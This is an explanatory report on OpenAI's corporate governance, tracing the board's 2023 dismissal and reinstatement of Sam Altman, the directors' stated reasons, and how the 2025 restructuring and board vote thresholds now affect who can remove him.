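# Who can still check OpenAI's chief executive after the failed removal of 2023

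## How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back

OpenAI is a San Francisco company that builds artificial intelligence models and sells access to them, mainly through the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that outperforms people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. Sam Altman, its chief executive, started OpenAI with Elon Musk and several others in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It later took billions of dollars from Microsoft and other investors, but the nonprofit's board of directors kept control of the business, including the power to choose its chief executive. The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By late the following Tuesday, it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving.

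In June 2023 Altman had described the board as a safeguard against himself, telling Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, quote the remark along with a critic's reply that, as it turned out, the board couldn't. The board did have the right to dismiss him and used it, but he had his job back within the week.

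### The board that controlled the business

The nonprofit, called OpenAI, Inc. until October 2025 and now the OpenAI Foundation, is a Delaware corporation without shares or owners, so no shareholder can vote its directors out. Its founders had pledged $1bn, but only about $130m arrived, by OpenAI's own count in The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. That was far too little for the computing power and staff it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise more.

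OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came ahead of their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

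OpenAI's investors had no vote on its board. Microsoft had committed about $13bn but held no seat, according to WABE's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama*. Venture capital firms such as Sequoia and Tiger Global also had no seats. They had bought in through tender offers, which are organised sales in which employees of a private company sell shares to investors. Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired*, adds that the investor documents she describes apparently contained nothing like a key-man clause, which protects investors when a named executive leaves. Karen Brenner of New York University told Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, that the board could make decisions unilaterally. The board also chose its own members, and The Economist described it as "answerable only to itself".

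The nonprofit's bylaws, its internal rules, set out how people could be removed. The version on file with California's attorney general, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), dates from January 2016. It made the directors the nonprofit's only members, and only members could elect or remove a director. They could remove one without cause, and without a meeting or notice if the number needed to win the vote at a full meeting signed a written consent. With six directors, that number was four.

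The power to dismiss an officer, such as the chief executive, belonged to the board. This too required no cause (subject to any employment contract), but the procedure was stricter. A special meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, including Altman, and acting without a meeting required every director's written consent, including his. But the text allowed four members to first remove Altman and his closest ally from the board in writing, without warning. Those four would then be the whole board and could dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent.

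The reported paperwork fits this fairly well. On 16 November, four directors signed a document ending Altman's employment, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The fit isn't perfect, since Confino reports that the directors removed the ally only shortly after they fired Altman. The members could amend the bylaws at any time, so the 2023 rules may have differed from those of 2016. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner harshly criticised how the board acted but accepted that it had the legal power to remove Altman as both director and chief executive.

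OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) had co-founded the company and worked there. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outsiders needed a fourth vote to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever supplied it. When the board announced the dismissal, it said that a majority of its members were independent, which was true only once Altman and Brockman had left the board.

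### Five days in November

The four directors had been talking for weeks. According to *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on a 2024 interview with Toner, they expected Altman to fight them as soon as he suspected their plan, so they told almost no one except their lawyers. They signed on Thursday 16 November.

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced on its website that Altman would leave both the company and the board, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would run OpenAI while the board looked for a permanent successor. Brockman was to lose the chair but keep his job; he quit as soon as he heard. Confino, citing Axios, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the decision about a minute before the public did. Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up a "sort of government-in-exile", as he called it in a *New Yorker* profile by Ronan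 Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. McCauley later testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

On Saturday 18 November, the board came under pressure and began talking to Altman about his return. Several senior researchers had resigned in protest, and Tiger Global and Sequoia, which had no formal say, were working behind the scenes to bring him back. Altman thought the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

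The talks collapsed on Sunday 19 November. The board said in a statement that it "firmly stands by its decision", and replaced Murati, who wanted to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Between that evening and the next morning, Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages, which became court exhibits in 2026. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked her whether things were going in a good or a bad direction. "Directionally very bad," she answered. She told him that the board had walked her through its reasons and did not want him in the meeting.

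By Monday 20 November, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, where Nadella had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Sutskever signed it too. Early that morning, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign".

Late on Tuesday 21 November 2023, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board (PBS, *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, 2023). Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair it. The other members would be Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only member kept from the old board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

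Neither Altman nor Brockman initially had a seat on the new board. According to Altman and Taylor's messages to staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, the board's first jobs were to find more directors, improve the governance structure and oversee an independent review by an outside law firm. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman also told staff in his message that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

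### The directors' reasons and Altman's answer

The only reason the board gave in its announcement was that, after a review, it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in their responsibilities. They gave no example. In Sunday's statement they repeated the complaint, saying that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Several outsiders, including The Economist, speculated that the directors might have fallen out with him over safety.

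In an interview with the *Wall Street Journal* soon afterwards, Toner added little, saying the aim was to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing* reports that in October 2023 she had co-written a paper suggesting that the release of ChatGPT had pushed rivals to rush out their own products. Altman complained that the paper had harmed the company, then canvassed support for removing her from the board. An earlier *New Yorker* report had called this campaign a major factor in the directors' decision. Under the 2016 bylaws, Altman could have used the same four-signature rule to remove Toner that she and the other directors used to remove him.

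Specifics came in May 2024, when Toner appeared on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. NBC San Diego's *Former OpenAI board member explains why CEO Sam Altman was fired* sets out her list:

- The board had no advance word of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found out on Twitter.
- Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI startup fund.
- He gave them inaccurate information, more than once, about the few formal safety processes that the company had.
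- In October 2023 two executives came to the board with screenshots and other records, and told the directors that he was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI.

Helen Toner said that Altman had an innocuous explanation for each incident, but that after years of them, the four directors who removed him, including her, could no longer believe what he told them.

Toner and McCauley repeated much of this under oath in 2026. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now has a competing AI business, had sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and the case went to a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. In a video deposition, McCauley grouped the board's concerns under resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, and she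 thought that others at the company were copying his behaviour. Toner described a pattern of conduct rather than a single act. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reported from the courtroom that learning about ChatGPT from screenshots had not even surprised her, because she was used to the board not knowing much.

Cross-examined at the trial, Altman denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying" and called himself honest and trustworthy, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Farrow and Marantz report that the directors pressed him, on a call in the days after the dismissal, to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the line recall him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he did not remember this, but he did not deny it. He is closer to his critics on the legal question. In a podcast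 interview that came up at the trial, he accepted that the board had the legal ability to fire him but said that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure of its own kind. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* records that OpenAI's lawyer then had him clarify that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

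The directors' case against Altman is fairly strong on candour. Their account has stayed the same from 2023 to 2026, and people with other interests back parts of it. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, testified that all the directors had objected to the lack of any warning. Her testimony should be discounted somewhat because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite. Her testimony needs less discounting because she wanted him to stay.

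The evidence that he concealed a particular danger is weaker. Toner's complaint about safety processes comes closest among the directors' own statements, but she gave no example that an outsider could check. Musk's lawyers alleged more specifically that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was necessary. But they put this to their expert on nonprofit governance as an assumption, so he could comment only on what a board should do if it were true. He thought that no board could accept it. Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related".

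The disagreement is over whether a persistent lack of candour is enough reason to remove a successful chief executive when nobody can point to a specific disaster. Toner argues that a board cannot oversee anything if it cannot believe its chief executive, and that OpenAI's board existed for oversight. Foley & Lardner make the opposing case. Altman had helped to bring in $13bn and the computing power that came with it, and a tender offer at a valuation of $86bn was about to make many employees rich. The lawyers doubted that the law allowed directors to put the interests of humanity, which are hard to ascertain, wholly above those of the company's investors and employees.

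Few people defend the process the directors followed. Murati testified that she pressed them for a fuller justification and that they had not followed a process anyone could trust. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* accepts that the board had reasons for secrecy but finds it baffling that, after weeks of discussion without a leak, it had no statement ready and no executives on the record. Some trial testimony blamed bad legal advice, but the experts in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the likelier cause. Toner thought people had withheld help she was counting on. Murati would not tell her own team how much her complaints had contributed to the decision. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position would influence the outcome.

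### Four tests for a check

Nobody overruled the board during those five days. No court intervened, and no investor had the votes to. The board's legal power worked as the 2019 structure intended when four directors with no duty to maximise anyone's profit removed the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars. The same board then reversed its decision because the company's staff would otherwise have left. The episode shows that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive is not enough to make the dismissal last, though it does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman or the staff were right to want him back.

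In this report, a "check" is a person or body that can stop or reverse a decision of the chief executive, or remove him, and make that outcome last. Each person or body that might restrain Altman today, from the new board to state officials, can be judged on its power, its information, its independence and its ability to withstand the reaction to its decision. The events of 2023 provide an example of each.

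Power is the easiest to establish, because it is mostly written down. A body has power if its bylaws, a contract or the law give it the right to do the thing in question. In 2023 the board had the right to dismiss Altman with four signatures, and nobody outside the board, including Microsoft, could veto the decision.

OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They could have objected to it, delayed it or asked for more safety work, but only if they had known about it beforehand. A board needs a way to find out what the company is planning, preferably without relying on the chief executive it oversees.

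Independence means that the people who would have to act do not depend on the chief executive for their job, their money or their seat. The three outside directors held no equity in OpenAI and did not work there. Sutskever, who did work there, was the one who changed sides on the Monday. One case can't prove much, and he may simply have feared, as Murati did, that the company would fall apart. But an employee who votes against his chief executive faces consequences at work that an outside director does not.

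Finally, a board must be able to withstand the reaction to a dismissal, and the 2023 board could not. It appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and the first was working for Altman's return almost from the start. It had no successor whom the staff would accept, no public explanation that could compete with Altman's, and no way to resist pressure from Microsoft, whose data centres OpenAI depended on to train and run its models. Some of this was carelessness, but some followed from the directors' belief that they could remove Altman only by surprise. A board that keeps a dismissal secret from everyone cannot line up a successor, brief the senior staff or reassure its main supplier before the news breaks. After it broke, the pressure also became personal. Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her, according to *One of the two female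 OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023).

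## What it now takes to remove the chief executive

In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors could dismiss Sam Altman with a single vote because they controlled the business directly. OpenAI has had two boards since 28 October 2025, when it completed a restructuring that it calls a recapitalization. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Altman is chief executive of OpenAI Group, and its board can dismiss him.

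Removing Altman now takes a vote by the Group's directors. The Foundation's board can no longer remove him itself, but it chooses those directors, so it can still bring about his removal by changing who sits on the Group's board.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

OpenAI at first planned to end the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed a company that would run its own business, while the nonprofit pursued charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. Two months later it was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk, according to *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025). In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would control the new company and hold a significant stake in it.

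The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote the Foundation's control over the Group's board into the terms on which they agreed not to oppose the restructuring. These terms (the state agreements) are set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI and a matching statement from Delaware. Under them, the Foundation holds Class N stock, a special class of shares in the Group. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the Group's directors. It can also remove them, as can shareholders by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation keeps these rights for as long as it holds the Class N stock, and only its board can decide to give the stock up.

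None of this depends on how many ordinary shares the Foundation has. It held about 26% of the Group when the restructuring closed, slightly less than Microsoft.

The boards of the Foundation and the Group have nearly the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation's directors as Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Altman. All but Kolter also serve on the Group's board. Kolter attends the Group's meetings without a vote and chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring. That brought the Foundation to ten directors and the Group to nine, who are Altman and eight directors who do not work for the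 company.

The state agreements also gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. It had not named one by early September.

### The direct route and the two-thirds rule

Under bylaws that the Group adopted in October 2025, dismissing the chief executive reportedly takes two thirds of the nonemployee directors. The public evidence for this is weaker than for the Class N stock, because the rule does not appear in California's agreement or in OpenAI's description of its structure. The evidence comes from an analysis by David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers called as a governance expert at the trial. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026) summarised the analysis the day after it came out in court documents on 10 May.

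Schizer was a paid witness against OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom that he charged $1,500 an hour and estimated he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. His pay is a reason for caution about his opinions, such as his view that OpenAI had departed from the customary practices of nonprofits. It matters less for his account of what a bylaw requires, because OpenAI has the text and could easily show if he had misread it.

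The court never ruled on his analysis. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (Tufts Now, *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?*, 2026). The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims without ruling on OpenAI's conduct as a charity. OpenAI had hired its own experts, including the law professor Daniel Hemel, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that worked for OpenAI on the case.

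Dismissing the chief executive takes two thirds of the eight nonemployee directors, which means six votes, so any three directors can block it. In 2023 Altman had a vote himself, so his opponents needed four of the other five directors, and two allies would have saved him. He would now need three. The table compares the votes, using the two-thirds rule as Drecksler describes it and assuming that everyone entitled to vote does so.

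| Vote | Who votes | Votes needed | Allies Altman needs to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's board dismisses him, November 2023 | Six directors, including Altman | 4 | 2 |
| Group's board dismisses him, May 2026 | Six nonemployee directors | 4 | 3 |
| Group's board dismisses him, since July 2026 | Eight nonemployee directors | 6 | 3 |
| Foundation's board replaces Group directors, since July 2026 | Ten directors, including Altman | 6 | 4 |

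On these numbers, the new rule protects Altman less than "two-thirds supermajority" suggests. His opponents need six of the eight other directors, or 75%, where in 2023 they needed 80%. The better comparison is with an ordinary majority on today's board, which would take five votes if Altman and the eight others all voted. The new rule requires six.

Drecksler reports Schizer as noting that Altman would need only two directors besides himself to keep his job, at a time when the Group had seven voting directors. That does not fit a rule requiring two thirds of the six nonemployee directors, because four of them could then dismiss Altman and he would need three allies to prevent it. Two allies would be enough if the rule required two thirds of all seven voting directors, including Altman, because dismissal would then take five votes, and Altman and two others could hold the total to four.

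On the nine-member board, a two-thirds vote to dismiss Altman would take six of the other eight directors whether or not he is counted in the total, since he would presumably vote for himself. If one of the eight left, dismissal would take five of the remaining seven if only nonemployee directors counted, and six of the seven if Altman counted too.

Drecksler adds that, by the proxy adviser ISS's count, only just over a third of S&P 500 companies still had supermajority rules in 2024, and that most governance organisations think such rules entrench management. The comparison is loose because figures of this kind usually cover shareholder votes, such as those to approve a merger or amend a charter, whereas OpenAI's rule applies to directors deciding whether to keep the chief executive. Rules like OpenAI's are quite possibly rarer, but the ISS figure can't show whether they are.

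### The indirect route through the Foundation

If fewer than six of the eight nonemployee directors want Altman out, they can turn to the Class N stock. The Foundation's board would use it to remove one or more of his supporters from the Group's board, and the remaining directors would vote on him again. Removing Altman himself from the Group's board would not be enough, because he would still be chief executive.

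California's agreement does not specify what majority the Foundation needs for its decision. Under the 2016 bylaws that OpenAI filed with California, the board acts by a majority of the directors present, as long as more than half of all directors attend. Those bylaws capped the board at seven members and it now has ten, so OpenAI must have changed them since. But a simple majority is also Delaware's default rule, and Drecksler gives it as the nonprofit's old threshold, so six votes would be enough with all ten directors present.

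If five of the eight nonemployee directors want to dismiss Altman and three want to keep him, the motion fails on the Group's board because it needs six votes. The same five also sit on the Foundation's board, where Kolter has a vote as well. If he sides with them, they have six of the ten votes there and can remove one of Altman's three supporters from the Group's board. That leaves seven nonemployee directors on the Group's board, and a second motion to dismiss Altman passes because five of seven is more than two thirds.

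If only four of the eight nonemployee directors want Altman out, they and Kolter have five votes at the Foundation. Their motion fails in a tie if Altman and his four supporters vote against it, but it passes five to four if Altman stays away from the meeting. The Foundation could then remove two of his supporters from the Group's board, leaving six nonemployee directors, and the four who want him out would be exactly two thirds of them.

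In a close vote, it matters whether Altman may vote at the Foundation. The 2016 bylaws gave every director one vote and made no exception for an officer whose own job was at stake. Their conflict-of-interest rules covered contracts and transactions between the nonprofit and its directors, and otherwise required directors to follow the conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its current policy, according to Not For Private Gain.

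Delaware law does not clearly bar Altman from the vote either. A director's duty of loyalty requires him to put the corporation's interests ahead of his own, and Foley & Lardner explain that this applies to nonprofits much as it does to ordinary companies. If Altman used his vote to save his job, his opponents would have grounds to challenge it in court. But his lawyers could answer that he had no personal interest, because the Foundation would be voting on somebody else's seat on the Group's board. His abstention would not help his opponents much, because the 2016 wording requires a majority of the directors present, and they would still need six votes if he attended without voting.

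A second Foundation-only director would change these vote counts more than the wording of the requirement suggests. If one of the eight gave up a seat on the Group's board, seven nonemployee directors would remain there, and dismissing Altman directly would take five of them. If a new director joined only the Foundation's board, the Group's board would not change and the Foundation would have eleven directors. In either case, four of the Group's nonemployee directors, together with Kolter and the second Foundation-only director, would have the six votes needed to reshape the Group's board, even if Altman voted. Each Foundation-only director reduces by one the number of the Group's directors who must turn against Altman.

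The indirect route could also be fast. If the Foundation's directors can still remove one another by written consent, as the 2016 bylaws allowed, six people could do everything on paper in a day:

1. As members of the Foundation, they remove Altman and his three supporters from its board.
2. As the whole remaining board, they unanimously remove the same four people from the Group's board.
3. The five of them who sit on the Group's board are now its only directors, and they unanimously dismiss Altman.

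The two-thirds rule would not be an obstacle, since every nonemployee director left on the Group's board would be in favour. But removing four directors in one day would probably provoke lawsuits and a worse reaction than removing two did in 2023, so a cautious board seems unlikely to do it.

### Changes that need the Foundation's approval

The Class N stock also lets the Foundation refuse certain changes at the Group. Under the California agreement, the Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

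- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its charter that states its mission;
- sell material assets or agree to a deal that counts as a liquidation, which generally includes a takeover;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that carry a vote on directors, with an exception for one class of shares in acquisitions;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Foundation's rights as holder of the Class N stock.

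These approvals give fairly good protection to the Foundation's power to choose directors. For example, a new share issue cannot give an investor a rival right to elect directors unless the Foundation agrees or the exception for acquisitions applies. The approvals protect that power less well against a change in how the Group's directors make decisions. Every amendment to the governance guidelines needs approval, but a bylaw amendment needs approval only if it harms the Class N rights, and the two-thirds rule is reportedly in the bylaws.

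If the Group raised the threshold to three quarters, the Foundation would still have the same power to appoint and remove directors. The Foundation could argue that the higher threshold made that power less useful, but the Group could reasonably reply that the power itself had not changed. The Group could probably also return to a simple majority without asking the Foundation. How well the two-thirds rule protects Altman therefore depends on who can amend the Group's bylaws, and by what vote. If a bare majority of its board could, five directors might repeal the rule and dismiss him at the same meeting. Companies with supermajority rules often prevent this by requiring the same supermajority to repeal them.

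A stock market listing could change these arrangements. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September 2026 to confirm that the Class N rights would survive an initial public offering. OpenAI confidentially filed a draft registration statement in May 2026, and Altman has ruled out a listing before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. The company must publish the statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Such filings normally include the charter and bylaws, so outsiders should then be able to read the two-thirds rule.

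### How much the Foundation controls

OpenAI answers its critics that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time". This is a real power, because the Foundation does not need a reason and no investor, including Microsoft, can veto its choice. OpenAI also defends the overlap between the boards as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". Two boards with different members could issue conflicting instructions, and in a crisis each could claim to speak for OpenAI. The overlap also helps keep the Foundation informed, because its directors attend the Group's meetings and see the Group's papers.

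In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the coalition Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power to hire and fire the Group's directors becomes "effectively meaningless" if the directors who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the company. A director who has just voted to keep Altman is unlikely to vote, as a member of the Foundation's board, to remove himself from the Group's board for it. In that case, the coalition adds, the Class N stock mainly strengthens the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. This fits the origin of the idea in early 2025 as a defence against Musk.

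Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics some support at the Musk trial when he indicated that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the Group as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. OpenAI could fairly reply that he was asked about research staff, not oversight. Still, the Foundation had no chief executive in September 2026, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of any staff to help its directors supervise the Group. Without such staff, a director with doubts about Altman would have to rely largely on people who work for him.

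OpenAI's rival Anthropic separates the two roles more clearly. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an independent trust that can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, although the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. At OpenAI, the Foundation can appoint every director of the Group, but eight of the nine people at the Foundation who might vote against Altman are also the Group's nonemployee directors.

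The overlap would matter less if the eight directors judged matters separately in each role, as the law expects. As Foundation directors, they owe their duties to the mission and the public. As Group directors, they must also weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety and security, where the Group's charter requires them to consider only the mission. If Altman misled them about a safety test, they would have a good argument for ignoring the share price when voting on whether to remove him, but if he misled them about a business deal, they would probably have to consider it. OpenAI has not explained publicly where it draws the line between safety matters and business ones, and the directors' preparation for switching roles is an annual training session.

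The critics are right that the Foundation is a weak check on a board that mostly supports Altman, because nearly the same people would have to change their minds. But it could matter when the directors are divided. If the Group's board split five to three, Altman would survive the direct vote but could lose the indirect one through the Foundation, provided that Kolter voted against him.

### Why OpenAI might want a higher threshold

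The 2023 board dismissed Altman with the minimum of four votes, and lost one of them when Ilya Sutskever changed sides three days later. A group of six directors out of eight could lose one and still have a majority. They would also have had to persuade more of their colleagues beforehand, which makes it more likely that somebody asks who will run the company immediately afterwards. The reported rule also improves on 2023 by counting only directors who do not work for the company. Under that rule, Sutskever and Brockman would have had no vote on whether to remove their own boss.

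A failed dismissal could also do severe damage. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive in 2023, argued at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not come back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report. She was defending her own part in bringing him back, so she is hardly neutral. But she has since left to found a competing company and has testified to her concerns about how he led OpenAI, and the staff's threat to leave supports her account.

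The dismissal did not fail for lack of votes, which weakens this argument. A unanimous board that was just as unprepared to name a successor or explain its decision would probably have faced the same threat from the staff. A larger majority is also harder to assemble in secret, and the 2023 directors thought secrecy was essential.

The reported two-thirds rule can also keep a chief executive in office after most directors have lost trust in him. If five of the eight nonemployee directors could no longer believe what Altman told them, and the Foundation did not step in, he would stay on, and the same five would have to decide how far to rely on his account of the next model. The rule also doesn't require the board to name a successor or put its reasons in writing before dismissing anyone, as a rule written for the failures of 2023 could have done.

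## Who sits on the board, and how it has used its power

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, are the only directors who have served continuously since the deal that brought Altman back. Sitting directors still choose new ones, so the rest of the current board was chosen by the three people who took over in November 2023 or by directors who joined after them.

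### From three directors to eleven

Altman's side and the directors who had dismissed him negotiated the new board, and OpenAI's staff also influenced it. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), employees threatening to leave wrote a letter demanding two new lead independent directors. They proposed Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. Taylor became chair, but Hurd did not return. Larry Summers took the third seat, and Altman's critics kept only D'Angelo's vote.

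On 8 March 2024 the three directors returned Altman to the board and added three outsiders. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June 2024. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August, and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who heads the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners, joined in January 2025.

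Two of these directors have since left, neither in a known dispute with Altman. Simo went to work for him in 2025, running OpenAI's applications business. Summers resigned in November 2025, after a congressional committee released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Vélez founded the digital bank Nubank, which has more than 135 million customers, and was earlier a partner at Sequoia, an OpenAI investor. Vince has run the bank BNY since 2022 and spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where he was at one point chief risk officer. *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理* (康, 2026), the Chinese-language source for these careers, also gives Taylor's reasons for choosing them: they had used technology to reshape financial services, and their experience would help OpenAI serve more people and businesses around the world. *OpenAI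 adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the appointments with a possible stock market listing in 2027.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, bringing it to eleven directors. The table lists the ten directors other than Altman. The last column gives the commercial ties to OpenAI or its market that the coalition Not For Private Gain listed shortly before Christiano's appointment.

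| Director | Joined | Background | Ties on the coalition's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | November 2023 | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Before 2023 | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's chatbot service, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | None |
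| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | None |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Former director of the National Security Agency | None |
| Zico Kolter (Foundation only) | August 2024 | Professor at Carnegie Mellon | None |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Head of Global Infrastructure Partners | His firm is a partner in a $30bn AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Founder of Nubank | Nubank is an OpenAI customer |
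| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chief executive of BNY | BNY is an OpenAI customer |
| Paul Christiano (Foundation only) | September 2026 | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Joined after the list |

Altman was on the board when it chose six of these ten people, from Nakasone onwards. OpenAI has not explained how much say he had in the searches, and a chief executive who sits on a board usually has a say in who joins it. But nothing public shows that he picked any of them, and Christiano would have been a strange choice for a chief executive who wanted a board that wouldn't challenge him.

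The newcomers also make the board better equipped for a crisis than the board that dismissed Altman. Today's directors include people who have led a bank, an intelligence agency and a large charity, and Taylor has the experience to run OpenAI himself for a few months. Investors and customers would probably be more willing to hear this board out if it dismissed Altman.

### What the lawyers found in 2024

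Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI released the results of the independent review that the new directors had promised in November. Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee, had hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to examine his dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of 8 March 2024, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers.

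The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between Altman and the old board. They found that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but too quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems, not to destabilise the company. The lawyers also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

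Taylor and Summers concluded that Altman was the right person to lead OpenAI. The board also announced new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and additional committees. Altman said he should have handled a disagreement with a former director, evidently Helen Toner, with more grace.

The finding about trust fits what the old directors had said all along, that they could no longer believe Altman. The finding about safety is harder to reconcile with Toner's later complaint that he misinformed the board about safety processes, but the two are compatible if the directors objected to being misled, whatever the subject.

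OpenAI never published the review. The public summary omits which of the directors' allegations the lawyers confirmed and whether they thought Altman had lied. "A loss of trust" could therefore mean that Altman had repeatedly misled the directors, or that they had grown suspicious of an honest man. Toner and Tasha McCauley complained in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI had given few specifics to support its conclusion, and that employees, the press and the public had not seen the report.

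The lawyers' finding that the chief executive's conduct "did not mandate removal" is also an easy standard to meet, because very little short of serious wrongdoing obliges a board to dismiss anyone. The old directors had claimed only that removing him was the right decision. Toner and McCauley left open whether the head of an ordinary company should lose his job for the same conduct, but argued that the head of OpenAI should, because the board's purpose was to protect a public mission. The lawyers' finding does not contradict that argument.

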